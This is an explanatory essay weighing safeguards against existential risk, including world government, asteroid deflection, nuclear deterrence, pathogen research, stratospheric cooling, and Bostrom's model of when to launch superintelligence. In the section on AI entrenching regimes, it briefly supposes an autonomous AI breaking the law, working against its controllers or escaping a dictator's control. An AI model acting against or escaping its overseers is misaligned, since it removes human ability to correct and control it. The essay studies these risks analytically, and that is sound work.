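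According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024), even the most successful totalitarian regimes rarely survive more than a few decades. Caplan argues in "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), that they could have lasted much longer. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home and lost power only because he lost a war. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their regimes were most secure while millions were starving. The regimes softened later because new leaders no longer wanted to sacrifice lives and wealth.

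A regime can keep out news of freer countries by cutting itself off, as North Korea has, but then it can't borrow ideas and falls behind its rivals, who may eventually be able to overthrow it. A worldwide regime would have no rivals, so it could stagnate without that risk.

Caplan doesn't think better surveillance alone would make totalitarianism last longer. After Stalin, the Soviet government kept a whole country in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The main danger to such a regime is a secret sceptic who rises through the party, as Gorbachev did. Technologies that reveal or prevent private doubts would therefore help it more than cameras, and so would drugs that kept a dictator alive indefinitely.

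He estimates the chance that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more:

| Assumption | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| None, given everything he knows | 5% |
| The number of countries doesn't fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents decide how to use it | 3% |
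| The same screening exists under extensive government regulation | 10% |

Caplan admits that these numbers involve guesswork. They imply that he puts the chance of a single world state at no more than about 20%, since a higher chance would push his overall estimate above 5%. They also imply that lasting tyranny is 250 times as likely under a single state as in a world with as many countries as today.

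World government may not cause all of that difference. A tyrant who conquers the world also reduces the number of countries to one, so the 25% could include cases where tyranny came first. Caplan can't rely much on such cases, though, because he thinks a world government will begin democratically or not at all. Bostrom suggested to him that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan replied that a world democracy would have at least a modest chance of becoming totalitarian, and that no free country would then remain outside it.

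His estimate covers any regime that lasts a thousand years or more, not only permanent ones. 80,000 Hours has perpetual regimes in mind when it calls 5% too high, so the two may disagree less than it seems. How long a tyranny lasts matters for the choice. If a good future would last a million years, a thousand years of tyranny at *t* = 1 loses about 0.2% of its value, provided humanity fully recovers. A permanent tyranny that begins at once loses a thousand times as much.

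Tyranny can also make other disasters worse. Caplan notes that people under totalitarian rule are afraid to report bad news, and that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. Such regimes can be very effective against dangers they take seriously, but they are less likely to notice dangers in advance. They can also cause a devastation directly. The Khmer Rouge presided over the deaths of about a quarter of Cambodia's population in three years. If a world government did the same globally, that alone would pass Bostrom's 15% threshold.

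### Whether AI would entrench a regime

Advanced AI could solve the succession problem that weakened earlier regimes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that a regime could take a snapshot of a perfectly loyal AI and keep replacing its workforce with fresh copies. AI could also search vast amounts of data for dissenters. If AI officials did the party's work, far fewer secret sceptics would rise through it.

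*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts the opposite, that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Police can threaten a person into obedience, but they can't do this to an autonomous AI, which might break the law or work against the regime. AI could also put many citizens out of work and give them a reason to rebel.

These predictions differ mostly over whether a regime could control its AI. If it could, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* seems closer to the truth, because discontented citizens would face an army and police force that never changed sides. If it couldn't, the regime might fall, but an AI that escaped a dictator's control wouldn't necessarily leave people free. 80,000 Hours adds that ordinary technology can also help the opposition, since mobile phones make organizing easier. Anyone trying to become a permanent dictator would still face formidable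 barriers, and a later overview, *Stable totalitarianism*, says this kind of lock-in is not particularly likely but can't be dismissed. It also warns that totalitarians could capture institutions created to deal with global risks.

The case for a world government is weaker if that government uses AI to keep order. AI might make policing much more reliable, but it could also remove the main reason to expect a bad regime to end.

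### Who estimates the threat

A surveillance agency or world government would need a serious threat to justify its powers, and it would probably have the best access to evidence about that threat. This gives it a strong incentive to exaggerate. In the running example, a free safeguard is worth having at *t* = 0 only if the chance of extinction without it is above 1.5%. If the true chance is 1% and an agency reports 3%, people will adopt a safeguard that causes more existential catastrophes than it prevents.

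Caplan thinks the risk of totalitarianism rises whenever a large movement believes that the world faces a grave danger that only great sacrifices can avert. His "particularly scary scenario" is that exaggerated fears of doomsday become the reason for world government. This could happen gradually. For example, countries might replace a series of separate environmental treaties with a global agency, and since environmental policy affects the whole economy, the agency could end up doing much of what national governments do now. He accepts that a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity really is doomed without decisive action. But he thinks twentieth-century history shows that people tend to underrate moderation and inaction.

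Outsiders would find it hard to check an agency's claims. If there are no attacks, the system may be working, or there may never have been a threat. The agency could point to plots it had foiled, but it might have to keep the details secret so that nobody could copy them. Bostrom mentions the American journalist Howard Morland, who published secrets about the hydrogen bomb in 1979 because he believed secrecy protected the nuclear establishment from public scrutiny. Publishing the recipe for a real black ball to hold an agency to account would be disastrous.

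Other people have reasons to play the danger down. A company that profits from a technology, or a scientist who wants to publish first, gains from the research while everyone shares the risk. Official estimates are therefore not necessarily too high. It would be better for one body to assess the threat and another to run the safeguard, with neither the assessors' budget nor their careers depending on their findings. It would still be difficult to find assessors who could see the secret evidence and whom the public had reason to trust.

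### What would change each side's mind

Suppose a worldwide system would prevent 90% of the existential catastrophes that new technology would otherwise cause. The table shows how likely such a catastrophe must be without the system for the system to be worth having. The rows differ in how much the system adds to the chance of permanent tyranny, and the columns in how much worse the tyranny would be than the catastrophe.

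| Added chance of permanent tyranny | Equally great loss | Twice as great | Ten times as great |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 2.2% | 11% |
| 5% | 5.6% | 11% | 56% |
| 25% | 28% | 56% | Never worth having |

The bottom row is close to Caplan's estimate of the difference a single world state would make, if we treat his thousand-year tyranny as permanent. The threat must be measured over the same thousand years, which makes it larger than it first appears. If Toby Ord's estimate of one in six for this century held for ten centuries, the total risk would be 84%. Someone who believed this, and thought the system could prevent 90% of that risk, could accept even Caplan's 25% risk of tyranny unless they considered tyranny more than about three times as bad as extinction.

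Supporters of preventive policing and world government should therefore change their minds if the dangerous period is likely to be short, if defences usually arrive soon after the dangers, or if narrower measures could remove most of the threat. They should also change their minds if they come to think AI would allow whoever captured a world government to rule permanently, because a permanent tyranny would be a much greater loss than one that ended after a thousand years.

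Among the critics, Hanson would presumably be less sceptical if data showed that small groups were becoming able to do much more damage. Nielsen thinks a measure as extreme as Bostrom's should be considered only if the hypothesis is very likely true and a catastrophic technology is imminent, and he would need strong guarantees about how the surveillance worked. Caplan would need a reason to think that a single world state adds far less than 25 percentage points to the risk of lasting tyranny. A right to secede that the central government couldn't abolish might be such a reason, because countries that left could again show everyone else that a better life was possible. But a country that left could also stop monitoring its citizens, and one such country would be enough to defeat the safeguard against an engineered virus that could kill billions.

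## Asteroid deflection, nuclear deterrence and other safeguards with estimated failure risks

Caplan had to guess how dangerous a world government would be, because there has never been one. Researchers have more evidence about asteroid deflection, nuclear deterrence, research on dangerous pathogens, and cooling the planet with particles in the upper atmosphere. But in each case they understand either the threat or the risk from the safeguard much better than the other.

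### Asteroid deflection

Sagan and Ostro estimated the natural threat from asteroids at about 1 in 5,000 for the next century. They worried more about the misuse of deflection technology, but could not estimate its probability.

Sagan and Ostro reasoned that steering a passing asteroid into the Earth is harder than steering one away, but not by orders of magnitude. In 1994 astronomers knew of about 100 Earth-crossing asteroids around a kilometre wide or larger, and only about one a century would pass close enough for someone to divert it into the Earth. But there were probably about 2,000 in all, and if astronomers found them all, a suitable one would pass every five years or so. The survey that Sagan and Ostro recommended therefore also gives an attacker more asteroids to choose from, and it is now mostly finished. Byers and Boley (2023), in *Planetary Defence*, estimate that well over 90%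 of kilometre-sized objects have been found.

Founders Pledge replies that an asteroid would make a poor weapon. An attacker would have to steer it into the Earth, which is harder than making it miss. It would take weeks or months to arrive, everyone could see it coming, and it might destroy the attacker's own country. Sagan and Ostro worried less about generals than about someone like Hitler, who ordered the destruction of Germany in 1945. Founders Pledge answers that such a person would find biological weapons much cheaper.

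This reply is good, but part of it works against Sagan and Ostro's advice to wait, because defenders can push an asteroid back only if they have deflection technology too. If everyone waits except one secretive government, nobody else will be able to push back an asteroid it redirects.

The reply also has to show that misuse is extremely unlikely, because the natural threat is so small. Suppose comets make up a quarter of the original danger, the highest share Sagan and Ostro suggest, and the survey has removed 90% of the danger from asteroids. The remaining threat is about 1 in 15,000 per century, or 1 in 1.5 million per year. Even a system that removed all of it would do more harm than good if misuse added more than a 1 in 1.5 million chance per year of an equally bad impact. Arguments about military usefulness can't show that the chance of misuse is that small. But only the risk added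 by the system counts, and ordinary progress in rockets and navigation will give many countries much of the same ability anyway.

Comets would also account for about three quarters of that remaining threat. Astronomers might see a comet from the outer solar system only a few months before it hit, so waiting for a warning works much less well than for asteroids. Sagan and Ostro thought a defence against such comets was beyond the world's means and would add risks that were even less acceptable.

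Deflection can also fail without malice. It works by slightly changing an asteroid's speed, so that it crosses the Earth's orbit too early or too late to hit. If the push is too weak, the asteroid still hits, but somewhere else. *From impact refugees to deterritorialized states* (2021) calls this the "Real Deflection Dilemma", in which a mission to save some people necessarily endangers others who were safe. Byers and Boley point out that countries haven't agreed who would decide on such a mission, or what would happen if a permanent member of the UN Security Council vetoed it.

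Even missions with no defensive purpose could nudge an asteroid onto a more dangerous path. *Precautionary Planetary Defence* (2021) therefore discusses limits on missions to some asteroids, including private publicity stunts. It also discusses moving asteroids into "safe harbours" before they become a threat, which would mean using deflection much more often.

### Nuclear explosives for deflection

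DART moved its target by crashing into it, but a nuclear explosion could push much harder. In *Should Nuclear Devices Be Used to Stop Asteroids?* (2015), Baum wrote that a stockpile reserved for this purpose deserved serious consideration and, at first glance, shouldn't interfere with disarmament. In the 2019 analysis, Baum tentatively concluded against nuclear deflection and argued that, if other methods are also available, nuclear explosives may be needed only for the largest and most imminent impacts, which are very rare. The explosives' effect on the risk of war is much harder to judge.

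That effect matters because even an undetectably small increase in the risk of nuclear war could outweigh the programme's benefit. As a rough calculation, suppose the explosives could remove the entire remaining impact threat of 1 in 1.5 million per year, and that nuclear war has a 0.1% chance per year. If the two disasters are equally bad, the programme does net harm if it raises the chance of nuclear war above 0.10007%. If the impact would be ten times as bad, the limit is still only 0.1007%. Sagan and Ostro hoped that a common enemy in space would improve relations between countries, so the programme might also lower the risk of war by a similarly small amount.

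The benefit is also uncertain, because nobody has tried the method on a real asteroid. Palmer (2025) notes that a test would violate the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, and that a launch accident could scatter radioactive material in the atmosphere. Researchers therefore rely on models. Tomaswick (2026), in *Nuking An Asteroid on Short Notice Could Save Us*, describes two scenarios modelled at the China Academy of Launch Vehicle Technology. Rummler (2026), in *Asteroid defense hits a lump in the road*, reports that simulations at Sandia National Laboratories suggest the result on a lumpy asteroid could depend heavily on exactly where the X-rays from the explosion land.

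Detection has a clearer effect on the risk of war. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) paper *Accounting for Violent Conflict Risk in Planetary Defense Decisions*, also by Baum, warns that a military could mistake an asteroid exploding in the air for a nuclear attack. GCRI, which Baum directs, has documented 15 false alarms about nuclear attacks, none of which involved a real explosion. In 2018 an asteroid released 173 kilotons of energy above the Bering Sea, and the US military assessed it as a possible nuclear event. Warning militaries about incoming asteroids makes this mistake less likely without giving anyone a new weapon.

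### Nuclear deterrence

Under nuclear deterrence, a country threatens to retaliate against a nuclear attack. This should make attack or domination by a rival less likely, but the weapons could also cause a war through a crisis or a false alarm.

In 2008, the cryptographer Martin Hellman estimated the risk that nuclear deterrence fails. He counted three events in 50 years that could have led to a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962. Only one did, which gives a rate of 2% per year. He put the chance that such a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon at 10% to 50%, and gave the same range for the chance that this use leads to full-scale war. Multiplying these gives a yearly risk of 0.02% to 0.5%, or 2% to 39% over a century. He left out other routes to war, so the total should be higher.

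Forecasters give figures in the same range. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than ten million people by 2045. The median estimate was 5% among experts and 1% among superforecasters, or about 0.24% and 0.05% per year.

Estimates of nuclear risk differ partly because they describe different events. In Hellman's calculation, the chance that someone uses a nuclear weapon in a crisis is two to ten times the chance of full-scale war. People also disagree about whether near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis show that the world came very close to war or that leaders step back when war is close. The absence of nuclear war in the 77 years since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb doesn't settle the question, because a yearly risk of 0.1% would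 have given a 93% chance of avoiding war over that period, and a risk of 1% would still have given 46%. The record is strong evidence only against much higher risks, such as 5% a year, which would have given a 2% chance.

There is no comparable estimate of what would happen without deterrence. Baum says it is unclear whether nuclear weapons increase or decrease the risk from violent conflict, because they could make major wars rarer but more severe. The yearly chance of nuclear war is not enough on its own to reject deterrence, since without it some of those crises might have led to large conventional wars.

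In the 1980s, the philosophers Gregory Kavka and Douglas Lackey both used utilitarian reasoning but disagreed about whether the United States should give up its nuclear weapons unilaterally. Kavka applied his rule of minimizing the chance of any disaster and opposed disarmament, because he thought it would make Soviet attack or domination more likely than nuclear war was under deterrence. Lackey argued in *Missiles and Morals* (1982) that disarmament had the better expected outcome, because a two-sided nuclear war would kill far more people than a one-sided attack. Kavka replied that Lackey had underestimated the chance that the Soviet Union would attack or coerce a disarmed country.

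Some invented numbers show where Kavka and Lackey disagree. Suppose deterrence has a 10% chance of ending in nuclear war over the relevant period, and that nuclear war would be five times as bad as attack or domination. If disarmament has a 30% chance of leading to attack or domination, Kavka's rule favours deterrence, because 10% is less than 30%. Lackey's reasoning favours disarmament, because its expected loss is 0.3, compared with 0.5 for deterrence. Their methods give different answers only if the chance of attack or domination is between 10% and 50%. Both favour disarmament below that range and deterrence above it.

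Counting future generations could raise the ratio, if nuclear war might end civilization for good, or lower it, if a dominant power might establish a permanent tyranny. Governments also have a third option, which is to keep enough submarines to retaliate but give up plans to launch missiles before an apparent attack has landed. This would remove much of the danger from false alarms while keeping most of the deterrent, so even people who disagree about the rest of the debate could find it worthwhile.

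### Research on dangerous pathogens

Some scientists alter viruses to learn which natural ones could cause a pandemic. In 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier announced that his laboratory had made a form of bird flu that could spread between mammals. Scientists hope this work will help people prepare for natural pandemics, but an altered virus could escape and start one.

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, estimated that danger by multiplying a rate of at least 0.2% per year for accidental infections in a high-containment laboratory by a 5% to 60% chance that an infection would spread widely. This gives each laboratory a yearly chance of about 0.01% to 0.1% of causing a pandemic. According to Undark's *The Challenges of Calculating a Lab Leak Risk*, they projected that such a pandemic would kill between 20 million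 and 1.6 billion people. *Gain-of-Function Research* gives their expected toll as 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths for each year that one laboratory does this work.

Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, objected that these figures left out the safety measures in his own laboratory. He started with fewer than one infection per 70,000 worker-years, because the US records contained no infections with viruses. He then divided by 10 for better containment and training, by about 3 for vaccination and by 5 for prompt drug treatment. He also divided the chance of further spread by 20,000, mostly because treatment and quarantine should stop an infected worker from passing on the virus. Together these adjustments lower the risk by a factor of almost three million. He concluded that his laboratory would cause an outbreak far less often than once in 33 billion years. Even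 if every outbreak killed 1.6 billion people, the expected toll would be less than a tenth of a death per year.

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) replied that several of these factors were arbitrary. The original infection rate already included workers who had received vaccines or drugs, so Fouchier had counted some of that protection twice. They thought treatment and vaccination would make an infected worker five to eight times less infectious, rather than a hundred times.

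Their most important point is that the safety measures can all fail together. In three accidents involving the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff moved dangerous material out of a secure laboratory because they wrongly thought it was harmless. The workers who received it had no reason to take special precautions, and nobody would quarantine a person without knowing about the exposure. Multiplying the factors makes sense only if they are independent.

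The general formula for flawed safety arguments gives a more believable figure than Fouchier's. If there is a 1% chance that his argument is badly wrong, and the true risk in that case is 0.01% per year (the low end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range), the overall risk is one in a million per year, about 30,000 times his estimate. Even with the milder pandemic, that is an expected 20 deaths per laboratory-year.

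Other estimates are closer to Lipsitch and Inglesby's. A study that the US government commissioned from Gryphon Scientific put the yearly chance of a pandemic from accidents in this type of US research at 0.002% to 0.1%. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* doubles this to include deliberate misuse and multiplies it by four to cover the rest of the world, which gives 0.016% to 0.8%. Rocco Casagrande, who co-wrote the Gryphon study, told Undark that estimating the absolute risk was a bad idea because there is so little data on human error. He has more confidence in comparisons between different types of research.

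None of these figures includes the benefits. Fouchier notes that natural influenza pandemics have occurred about every 30 years, or 3.3% per year. If a laboratory adds a risk of 0.01% to 0.1% per year and the pandemics are equally bad, each year of its work must prevent between 0.3% and 3% of one year's natural risk to break even. That may be achievable, but the required benefit would rise in proportion if the altered virus were deadlier than an ordinary pandemic strain, and it could be far deadlier. Fouchier also argues that viruses adapted to animals may be less dangerous to people. Lipsitch and Inglesby reply that the experiments would then also be a poorer guide to which natural viruses threaten people, so the benefit would shrink along with the risk.

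The research looks worse as a safeguard against existential catastrophe. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* cites Toby Ord's estimates that natural pandemics pose a 0.01% existential risk over the next hundred years and engineered pandemics a 3% risk. Research that helps against natural pandemics but makes engineered ones slightly easier to create could therefore add far more existential risk than it removes. A 0.33% relative increase in the engineered risk would cancel the benefit of eliminating the natural risk entirely.

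The US government paused funding for some gain-of-function research in 2014 and restarted it in 2017 with a new review process. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order suspending federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until officials had completed a new policy. The suspension didn't cover research without federal money, but the order required a plan for it. Before counting any lost benefits, each laboratory-year of research that the government prevents saves at least 2,000 lives on average by Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate, and almost none by Fouchier's.

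### Cooling the planet

Particles in the stratosphere fall out within a year or two, so aircraft would have to keep replacing them. If the flights stopped while greenhouse gases remained high, most of the warming the particles had prevented would occur within a decade or two, which is known as termination shock. If 1°C came back in ten years, the planet would warm several times faster than it does today.

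Baum fears that a war or pandemic would set off this shock, but Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in 2018 that the risk is much smaller than most people assume. The particles would last long enough for a short interruption to do little harm, and a few powerful countries could keep spare equipment. They concluded that such a system should survive all but the most extreme catastrophes.

That is reassuring about terrorism, storms and political disputes, but extreme catastrophes matter most for existential risk. Under the earlier assumptions about nuclear war, a century of cooling had a failure risk of roughly 0.5% to 3%. If only one war in five also destroyed all the spare equipment, the failure risk would fall to between 0.1% and 0.6%. Ord puts the existential risk from climate change this century at about 0.1%, so even with good backups the programme could add at least as much existential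 risk as it removes. The case for it would have to rest mainly on preventing ordinary harms such as heat deaths and failed harvests.

These numbers depend on how much warming the particles offset. Aaron Tang and Luke Kemp, who also see termination after another disaster as the main concern, concluded in 2021 that a small, well-coordinated programme would add negligible risk. A programme that offsets half a degree while countries cut emissions could end without a disaster, but offsetting three degrees while emissions continue would be much more dangerous, and more so every year.

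### How the four compare

| Safeguard | Who or what could make it fail | Can people switch it off? | Must it exist before the threat is visible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid deflection | Any state or group able to move an asteroid | Yes, although the knowledge remains | Not for most asteroids, but probably for comets |
| Nuclear deterrence | Any nuclear-armed government, or a false alarm | Safely only if rivals disarm too | Yes |
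| Pathogen research | Any one laboratory | The experiments, but not the published results | Yes, if it is to help with the next pandemic |
| Stratospheric cooling | Anything that stops the flights for long enough | Only gradually | No, although it would take years to build |

Spreading control of a safeguard among more countries or laboratories can lower or raise the risk of failure. Extra aircraft in several countries make stratospheric cooling safer, because if ten countries could each keep the cooling going alone, all ten would have to fail for it to stop. Pathogen research and nuclear deterrence become more dangerous with more laboratories and more nuclear-armed states, because a bad enough mistake by any one of them is a failure. If ten laboratories each have a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a pandemic, the chance that at least one of them does is about 1% a year. A second country able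 to deflect asteroids would have both effects, since it could undo another country's attempt to steer an asteroid toward Earth but could also make such an attack itself.

Closing a laboratory immediately ends the risk of accidents there, but a country that gives up its nuclear weapons while others keep theirs may bring about the attack it feared. Estimates of failure risk for deterrence, as for stratospheric cooling, must therefore include the risk of failure during the years it would take to withdraw safely.

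Timing makes the largest difference to the risk that an asteroid deflection system is misused. Suppose the chance of misuse is one in a million per year. If the system stands ready for 500,000 years, the average interval between global impact catastrophes, the chance that someone misuses it is 39%. If engineers build it only after astronomers find a threatening asteroid 30 years before impact, and dismantle it afterwards, the chance is 0.003%.

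## Delay, learning and choices that cannot be undone

Astronomers will probably never find an asteroid that threatens Earth, so it works well to build a deflection system only if they do. If they don't, nobody has to run the risk of the system being misused. Waiting is valuable whenever people will learn something that could change their decision. But waiting can also be fatal, and a safeguard adopted too early may be impossible to remove.

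### Option value

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied whether to develop wild land that nobody could restore afterwards. Suppose developing a valley now is worth 10. Leaving it wild permanently is worth either 4 or 14, with equal chances, and people will find out which in ten years. Developing it then would be worth only 9, because of the income lost by waiting.

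The wild valley is worth 9 on average, so someone who ignores the chance to learn will develop it now and get 10. Someone who waits can keep the valley wild if that turns out to be worth 14, and otherwise develop it for 9. That gives an average of 11.5, so waiting is better. Arrow and Fisher called the gain from learning quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Here it is 2.5, because preserving the valley for now is worth 11.5 with learning and 9 without it. The argument doesn't require any dislike of risk, since it only compares expected values.

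It does require the development to be irreversible. If people could restore the valley for free, they could develop it now and change their minds later.

### When expected learning calls for more precaution

This argument for precaution doesn't carry over easily to dangers that build up gradually. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, consider a product that may turn out to be toxic, where the damage depends on how much people have used in total. Carbon dioxide is an example. They ask which of two societies should use less of the product now if both have the same beliefs about the danger but only one expects research to reveal more about it.

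When people expect research to show how dangerous a product is, they have one reason to use more of it now and one reason to use less. They have less need to cut back now because they will be able to match later cuts to the true danger. But their future use also becomes harder to predict, because it will depend on what they learn, and cautious people prepare for a less predictable future by using less today.

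A simple case shows how these effects can balance. Suppose each unit people hold back now gives them one unit of consumption later, but research has an even chance of showing that the product is harmless, in which case each unit gives them two. Let *h* again be Weitzman's measure of risk aversion. If *h* is 2, a little extra consumption is worth a quarter as much to people whose consumption has doubled. Holding back one more unit is then worth 2 × ¼ = 0.5 if the product is harmless and 1 if it isn't, an average of 0.75. Without research it is worth 1, so people who expect research should hold back less. If *h* is 0.5, the average is 1.21 and they should hold back more. If *h* is 1, research makes no difference.

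Gollier and colleagues find the same dividing line in their full model. More generally, expected research justifies earlier prevention only if people's prudence, which measures how much they save against future risk, is more than twice their risk aversion. Weitzman considered *h* = 2 plausible, and at that value the prospect of better science is a reason for slightly less prevention now.

This result changes little if people can't remove the product once they have released it. Spending on prevention can also be irreversible. Gollier and colleagues cite Charles Kolstad's point that a society that builds pollution-control equipment can't quickly recover the money if the damage turns out to be small. In a later chapter, Gollier and Treich conclude that the rule of keeping more flexibility when there is more uncertainty has a weak economic basis.

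However, these results assume that people will still be around to respond to what they learn. An existential catastrophe can happen before the research is finished.

### When both mistakes are permanent

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a threat is real. If it is, it has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. A permanent safeguard would remove whatever threat remains, but it has a 1% chance of causing an equally bad catastrophe itself. Ten years of research would reveal whether the threat is real, and one of the ten percentage points of danger falls within those ten years. Ignoring the tiny chance of two catastrophes at once, the total risks are:

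- **Never act:** 0.3 × 10% = 3%.
- **Act now:** 1%, whether or not the threat is real.
- **Wait, then act if the threat is real:** 0.3 × (1% + 1%) = 0.6%.

Waiting is the best choice only because people learn something in the meantime. If they waited ten years and then adopted the safeguard without learning anything, the risk would be 0.3% + 1% = 1.3%, which is higher than the risk of acting at once.

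Waiting becomes less attractive as more of the danger falls before people know the truth.

| Percentage points of danger in the first ten years | Total risk from waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | Wait |
| 1 | 0.6% | Wait |
| 2 | 0.9% | Wait |
| 3 | 1.2% | Act now |
| 5 | 1.8% | Act now |

The two choices are equally good at about 2.3 points. Building time matters for the same reason. If the safeguard takes another ten years to build, and another point of danger comes in that time, the total risk from waiting rises from 0.6% to 0.9%. This is why Bostrom considered setting up surveillance in advance and keeping it on standby.

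The research also has to be reliable. If it has a 10% chance of giving the wrong answer, waiting carries a risk of 0.91%, mostly because people might dismiss a real threat. If the chance of a wrong answer is above about 13%, they should act now.

Suppose next that the safeguard's failure would be four times as bad as the threatened catastrophe. Acting now is as bad as a 4% risk of the original catastrophe, so someone who has to choose today should reject the safeguard. But waiting is as bad as a risk of 0.3 × (1% + 4%) = 1.5%, which is better than acting now or never acting. So people who reject a safeguard today may still have good reason to prepare to adopt it later.

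There is less reason to wait if people can remove the safeguard later. Suppose that only a tenth of the safeguard's 1% risk falls in the first ten years, and that people will dismantle the safeguard if the threat turns out not to be real. Acting now then carries a risk of 0.1% + 0.3 × 0.9% = 0.37%, which is lower than the risk from waiting. Acting now remains better as long as less than about 43% of the safeguard's risk falls in those ten years. People who want to act early should therefore try to make the safeguard removable, though this may be hard because an institution can outlast the threat it was built for.

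### Bostrom's model of when to build superintelligence

Sometimes delay is itself the safeguard. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how long people should wait before launching AI that far surpasses human abilities. He counts only the interests of people alive now and leaves an analysis that includes future generations for later work.

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease. He thinks this is a better comparison than Russian roulette, which some critics use. The patient's chance of dying on any one day is small, but it adds up the longer the operation is delayed. Delaying superintelligence also carries a risk, because about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might prevent some of those deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing.

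He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the alternative is never to launch, an immediate launch with a chance *x* of killing everyone raises life expectancy as long as

$$(1-x) \times 1400 > 40,$$

which means that *x* is below about 97%. If success would extend people's remaining lives only to 60 years, the limit is 33%.

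People can also wait for safer technology. Suppose the chance of disaster starts at some level and falls by a fixed percentage each year. The table shows the best delay in years according to Bostrom's formula, when people value all years of life equally.

| Initial chance of disaster | Falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
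| 20% | 0 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 14.3 | 13.8 | 4.6 | 1.9 |

Long delays are best only when the danger is high and falls at a moderate rate. If it falls quickly, a short delay is enough, and if it hardly falls at all, the small gain in safety doesn't make up for the people who die during the wait. When the danger falls by a tenth of its current level each year, the best time to launch is when it reaches about 19%. Waiting another year would then lower the chance of disaster by about two percentage points, but 2.5% of people would die during that year, and about four fifths of them, or 2% of the population, would have lived to benefit from an immediate launch.

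Bostrom then adds several complications. With an initial risk of 50% and yearly progress of 10%, the best delay rises from 9.4 to 11.3 years if people value a year of life 3% less for each year they have to wait for it. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, the best delay falls to 6.7 years. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so giving their interests extra weight favours an earlier launch. Anti-ageing treatments that didn't depend on superintelligence would favour a later one.

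Progress on safety may also speed up once researchers have the finished system to study. In Bostrom's version with several phases, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", it can be worth hurrying to build the system. It is then often best to pause for a few months or years before deploying it widely.

He also lets people learn from safety tests. They start out believing that the danger is equally likely to be at any of seven levels, from 1% to 99%, with an average of 50%. The probability that a system fails a test equals its current level of danger. Leaving aside any safety work in the meantime, a single pass lowers the average to about 20%, while a single failure raises it to about 80%. The best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing. This is another example of option value, and it depends on decision-makers being willing to act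 on the results.

### How a pause could go wrong

Bostrom warns that these results don't support any particular policy, because a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. If it comes too early, people may refuse to pause again when it matters. Research might move to less careful countries or into secret military projects. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, AI could advance dangerously fast afterwards. Governments might also enforce the pause with a system of control that pushes the world towards totalitarianism.

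The pause might also never end. Under Bostrom's assumptions, with an initial risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, waiting 9.4 years raises life expectancy from 700 to about 910 years. That pause is worthwhile if its chance of becoming permanent is below about 24%. But if the initial risk is 20%, the best pause lasts eight months and adds less than one year to life expectancy. About a one in 1,300 chance of that pause becoming permanent would cancel the gain.

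The kind of pause matters as much as its length. Bostrom is least worried about a pause that a leading developer chooses to take while it is ahead, because it ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last longer and give more power to officials or the military. A worldwide ban could close the gaps that one country's ban leaves open, but it is the most likely to become permanent.

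### Objections to Bostrom's model

The mathematician Olle Häggström's strongest objection in *Full speed ahead!* is that Bostrom leaves out future people. Bostrom says he is considering only one perspective, which Häggström calls "a kind of deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom disown any reckless conclusion that readers draw. That charge seems a little unfair, because Bostrom announces the restriction in his subtitle and explains it near the start. But the surgery analogy is much easier to remember than the restriction, and it makes the gamble look more ordinary than it is, because a patient's death in surgery doesn't prevent all later generations from existing.

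The restriction greatly changes the results. Suppose that all that matters is whether humanity gets a long and good future, that this requires a successful launch, and that other dangers have a 0.1% chance per year of ending humanity first. If the risk from AI starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay is about 38 years instead of nine, and the risk at launch is about 0.9% instead of 19%. If the initial risk is 20%, the best delay rises from eight months to 29 years.

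Häggström's second objection is that people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. Bostrom considers people's concern for living relatives and friends, and thinks it roughly balances out because the young and the old care about each other. But many people also want humanity to continue after they die. Häggström doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000.

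Bostrom's own allowance for caution seems too weak to answer this. Under his main setting for risk aversion, with no discounting of later years, someone with 40 years left would accept a gamble with equal chances of immediate death and about 102 more years of life, which few people would do. In the simplest model, this setting lowers the highest acceptable risk only from 97% to 93%. The cautious planner in Growiec and Prettner's model would accept far less risk, though the gain there is faster growth rather than a longer life.

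Häggström also argues that nobody should launch superintelligence without informed consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population. The surgery analogy supports this, since doctors don't normally operate on a patient who refuses. But a vote wouldn't protect the minority who voted no or people who haven't been born.

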